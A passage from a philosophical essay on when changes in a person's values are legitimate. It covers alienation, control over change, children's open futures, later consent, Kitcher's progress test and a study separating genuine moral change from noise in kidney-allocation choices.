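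The harder cases involve people who know exactly how their values were changed and don't mind. An army sets out to break down a recruit's old attachments and replace them with loyalty to his unit. Ten years later he can describe every step, and he is now doing the same to other recruits. He isn't alienated from his loyalty. Christman can say that the training still distorts the man's reflection, and perhaps it does. But then the verdict depends entirely on the condition about distortion, and we can't apply that condition until we know which influences distort.

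Quante doubts that alienation is the right thing to look for. Christman says that only deep alienation is incompatible with autonomy, since everyone has some inner conflicts. Quante thinks this test excludes too little, but if milder alienation also counted, hardly anyone would pass. He would rather treat autonomy as a default that can be challenged. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, argues that tests based on endorsement and tests based on the absence of alienation both have trouble with what she calls Woody Allen cases, and she distinguishes two forms of endorsement to make sense of them. Her subtitle refers to "authentic alienation", which might describe, for instance, a man who worries constantly, as his mother did, and hates it, but whose worrying is as much a part of him as anything he approves of.

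### Could she have stopped?

Ammann, who sorted value changes into replacement, development and refinement, also distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of political institutions. In her example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something his friend can hear. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and comes to love jazz. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.

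Daniel and Elsa both now love jazz, so the problem in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it. Ammann proposes that what matters is how far the person directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stayed at home on any evening. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meeting, but after that the cult undermined her ability to choose. Ammann also allows for cases in between, such as Finley, who falls in love with jazz because a video site keeps recommending clips about it. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the site may encourage compulsive watching for commercial reasons, but nobody coerced Finley.

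One reader objected that some good changes can't allow for stopping, just as it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. Someone giving up cigarettes, for example, may hand them to a friend and tell him not to give them back for a fortnight, however much she begs. The reader proposed accepting such a change if the person would endorse it both now and with more knowledge. Ammann finds the objection reasonable, but replies that there may be several better-informed versions of a person, and that nobody knows what they would accept. She admits that her criterion will sometimes forbid a good change, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, if people couldn't back out. She would rather accept this because she thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse.

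The opposite difficulty also arises, when a person is free to stop but steadily loses the wish to. An altruist reading Carlsmith's novel, which turns its readers into egoists, could close it on any page, but by chapter ten she may no longer see why she should. The same could happen to Daniel, with a better result. To tell these cases apart, we seem to need a view about whether the person is learning something or losing something, and Ammann's criterion was meant to avoid needing one.

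Ammann calls her account provisional and still wants to test it on parenting and education. Small children are a serious problem for it. When Nadia was two, she bit her brother, and her parents taught her to care whether she hurt him. She didn't direct this change and couldn't have stopped it. If a legitimate change requires either kind of control, most of what decent parents do in the first few years is illegitimate, or at best the criterion doesn't apply to it yet. A natural amendment would require parents to gradually give the child the control she lacks at first. By fifteen, Nadia should be able to ask why kindness matters and get an answer.

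### Keeping a child's future open

Joel Feinberg proposed something similar in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A small child can't yet exercise some adult rights, such as choosing a career or a religion, but Feinberg argued that adults can violate these rights in advance by removing the choice before the child grows up. He called them rights-in-trust. One of his examples was Amish families in Wisconsin who wanted to take their children out of school at about fourteen. An education that prepares a child only for life on an Amish farm closes off most other lives before she can consider them.

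This explains why the father wronged Nadia by hiding the invitations, and why he would have wronged her even if the plan had failed and she had become a florist. He may have left her free to choose among a dozen branches of engineering, but he deprived her of years of practice at having friends.

Feinberg saw a paradox in this. If parents try to do what is good for the child, they can't simply consult the adult she will become, because they are helping to decide who that adult will be and what will be good for her. Parents who say "she'll thank us one day" face the same problem, because how they raise her affects whether she will. If they instead try to let her determine her own life, she needs a self to do so, and she can't have made that self from nothing.

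His answer was that a self doesn't have to appear all at once. A baby already has a temperament and some inclinations. Parents respond to these, the child makes small choices, and those choices affect what she is like when she makes larger ones. Her share in shaping herself grows as she does. Nadia's loyalty developed roughly like this, through saved bus seats and patched-up quarrels. His answer doesn't establish how large the child's share has to be at each age, but it does show that a child raised by parents can still have some self-determination.

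The right is easiest to apply when parents close an option deliberately. It is less clear what they should do when options compete. Suppose Nadia has fifteen free hours a week, and becoming a professional violinist or gymnast would each take ten hours a week from the age of six. Her parents can keep only one of these futures open. They could instead divide the time among ten activities, at an hour and a half each, which would give her a taste of each but probably rule out both careers. A wide choice is also not the only thing that matters. A girl who grows up in a family of fiddle players, in a village where everyone plays, has fewer options than Nadia would have with ten activities, but may have a better childhood.

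### Permission that comes later

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise that they were wise. He thought parents could justify them by what she will come to welcome, even if she doesn't welcome them now. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter also argued that later consent can justify interfering with someone for her own good. She recognised that this consent doesn't count if the interference itself produced it, as brainwashing would.

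The restriction is necessary but hard to apply to an upbringing, because nearly everything parents do affects the standards their child will later use. It may help to ask whether a given interference shaped the values by which the child later judges it. When Nadia was six, her parents held her hand while a dentist filled a tooth, although she screamed to go home. At thirty, she approves of what they did. The filling didn't shape the values she judges it by, so her approval carries some weight. Her thanks for the hidden invitations carry much less, because hiding them helped make her someone who doesn't miss parties.

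Many cases fall between these two. Suppose her ordinary parents, the ones who never hid anything, made her finish every model she started. She now approves of this because she thinks people should finish things, but she thinks so partly because her parents made her finish the models. Her approval can't settle whether they were right. Her experience is still relevant, because she can say whether the evenings were miserable and whether she still hears her mother's voice whenever she wants to give up on something.

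In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton argues that parents shouldn't enrol a child in a religion or any other contested view of how to live, and that her endorsing the view as an adult doesn't make the enrolment legitimate. He compares parents to a state, since both have great power over people who never agreed to it. Many liberals think a state shouldn't promote one religion, even if its citizens would eventually be grateful, and Clayton applies the same reasoning to parents. He thinks they may still teach a child to treat others justly.

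Clayton's argument deals well with the sect that raises contented believers, because it doesn't depend on whether they are content. But it also casts doubt on much that seems harmless. It allows Nadia's parents to teach her fairness, but not to set out to make her love nature, because that promotes one of many reasonable ideals. The same objection applies to parents who have a baby christened in a church that she can leave at any time. Most people don't think that such parents have wronged anyone. They may be wrong, but Clayton needs to persuade them that a family is enough like a state for the argument to hold, even though parents share their lives with a child in a way that governments don't.

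### Getting away from a problem

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher who follows John Dewey, is more interested in whether a change is an improvement than in who controlled it. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes his method as a way of identifying morally problematic situations and finding justified solutions. In a draft chapter, *Progressive Valuation*, he extends the method to personal values. He thinks progress in valuing is like a young violinist's. She improves when she overcomes faults in her technique or learns to play pieces that were beyond her. Her progress can't be measured in the usual way, by the distance left to a goal, because there is no perfect violinist for her to approach.

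On this view, people are justified in accepting a change of values as progress if it overcomes something they were justified in seeing as a problem. It really is progress if that acceptance stays justified however long they go on inquiring. For an individual, Kitcher looks at whether she chooses what to live for more freely, whether she pursues it more successfully, and whether she contributes more to other people's lives, provided that a gain in one doesn't spoil another. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill, whose father brought him up to be a reformer. In early adulthood, Mill realised that achieving all his aims wouldn't make him happy, and this brought on a breakdown. Wordsworth's poems and Harriet Taylor's company then opened up possibilities he hadn't imagined, and he revised his plans.

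Nadia's change from valuing winning to valuing achievement does well on this test. When she wanted to win, a game that her brother lost on purpose gave her no pleasure, and once she could beat him every time, she had nothing left to try for. Caring about doing difficult things well solves both problems. Her satisfaction also no longer requires somebody else to lose, though it still does on the evenings when she is thinking about Tom.

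Nadia's step from caring about the tree to caring about nature is a more open-ended kind of progress. At seven, she could tell her parents only that she liked the tree. Her later anger about the hedge and the stream had no obvious connection with it, and she couldn't have explained to the farmer why he should care. The idea of a habitat helps with these problems, but wanting as much nature as possible would also have helped, as would wanting people to protect the places that already exist. Kitcher can accept this, since he allows that two traditions might both make progress without ever agreeing. Nadia's change may therefore pass his test without the test showing that it was better than the alternatives.

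Nadia's third change, from loving the rabbit to being loyal to her friends, is really two changes. Becoming loyal solved problems she had with other people, such as quarrels and broken confidences. But it's hard to see what problem she solved by ceasing to love the rabbit. A friend laughed at it when she was ten, and she stopped being embarrassed once she no longer cared about it. Kitcher's condition that people must be justified in seeing a problem matters here, because it's debatable whether the fault lay in her valuing the rabbit or in the friend's manners. Such a change wouldn't surprise me in anyone's childhood, but it's probably fairest to say that Nadia lost her love for the rabbit and didn't need to lose it to become loyal.

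Manipulation can also solve a person's problems. If Elsa was lonely and bored before she joined the cult, she now has company and a passion for jazz. The fox, too, is no longer frustrated. Kitcher can answer both cases by asking whether the person's choice has become freer and whether the solution will survive further inquiry. Elsa's cult seems likely to fail the first test. But that test again raises the question of which influences make a choice less free, and nobody at thirty can know whether her solution will last indefinitely.

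### Change or noise?

All these tests assume that we know a change has happened. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, examined how hard it can be to tell. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts about the patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain, how much they used to drink and how long they had waited. Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, with 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

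The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. People who took more facts into account were less consistent, and those who took longer to answer were modestly less consistent. This suggests that not all of the inconsistency came from carelessness.

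Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. The more time had passed between two sessions, the less closely the two models matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then grouped people by how steady both their repeated answers and their models were.

| Repeated answers | Model of the person's choices | People | What happened over the sessions |
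|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Began with few facts and came to rely on even fewer |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Began with more facts and came to rely on fewer |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Went on using many facts in much the same way |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Went on using many facts but kept changing their weights |

The researchers split the sample at the median on each measure, so about half the people had to count as less steady, however little they changed. The groups show who changed more than others, but not how many people really changed their minds.

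The people in the first two rows are the most interesting for a theory of growth, because their values seem to have become simpler, much as one would expect from Ngo's account. Perhaps they worked out what mattered to them by making many choices, but they may also have grown tired after considering dozens of kidney patients and started looking only at the number of children. Keswani and colleagues point out that both explanations fit the answers. The people in the last row may have been reconsidering each case on its merits, or answering more or less at random. They tended to answer faster than the people in the third row, which is slight evidence for random answering.

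The researchers want to know which answers an AI system should learn from. When they trained models on each person's own choices, error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. They argue that such a system should follow genuine changes of mind and ignore changes caused by fatigue, but that researchers can't distinguish the two from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. The study covered days, not years, and the participants were members of the public judging invented patients. It doesn't show how often childhood values change, but it does show that a different answer on a different day is weak evidence of such a change.

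Asking Nadia for her reasons would help, though not always. Suppose someone asks her every few days whether she would leave a bridge design unfinished to help a friend move house, and she says yes eight times and no twice. If she explains that she had a headache both times she said no, we can probably ignore those two answers. If she says she had just walked across a footbridge with a loose handrail, it could be that she was briefly preoccupied with handrails or that she had remembered why the work matters.
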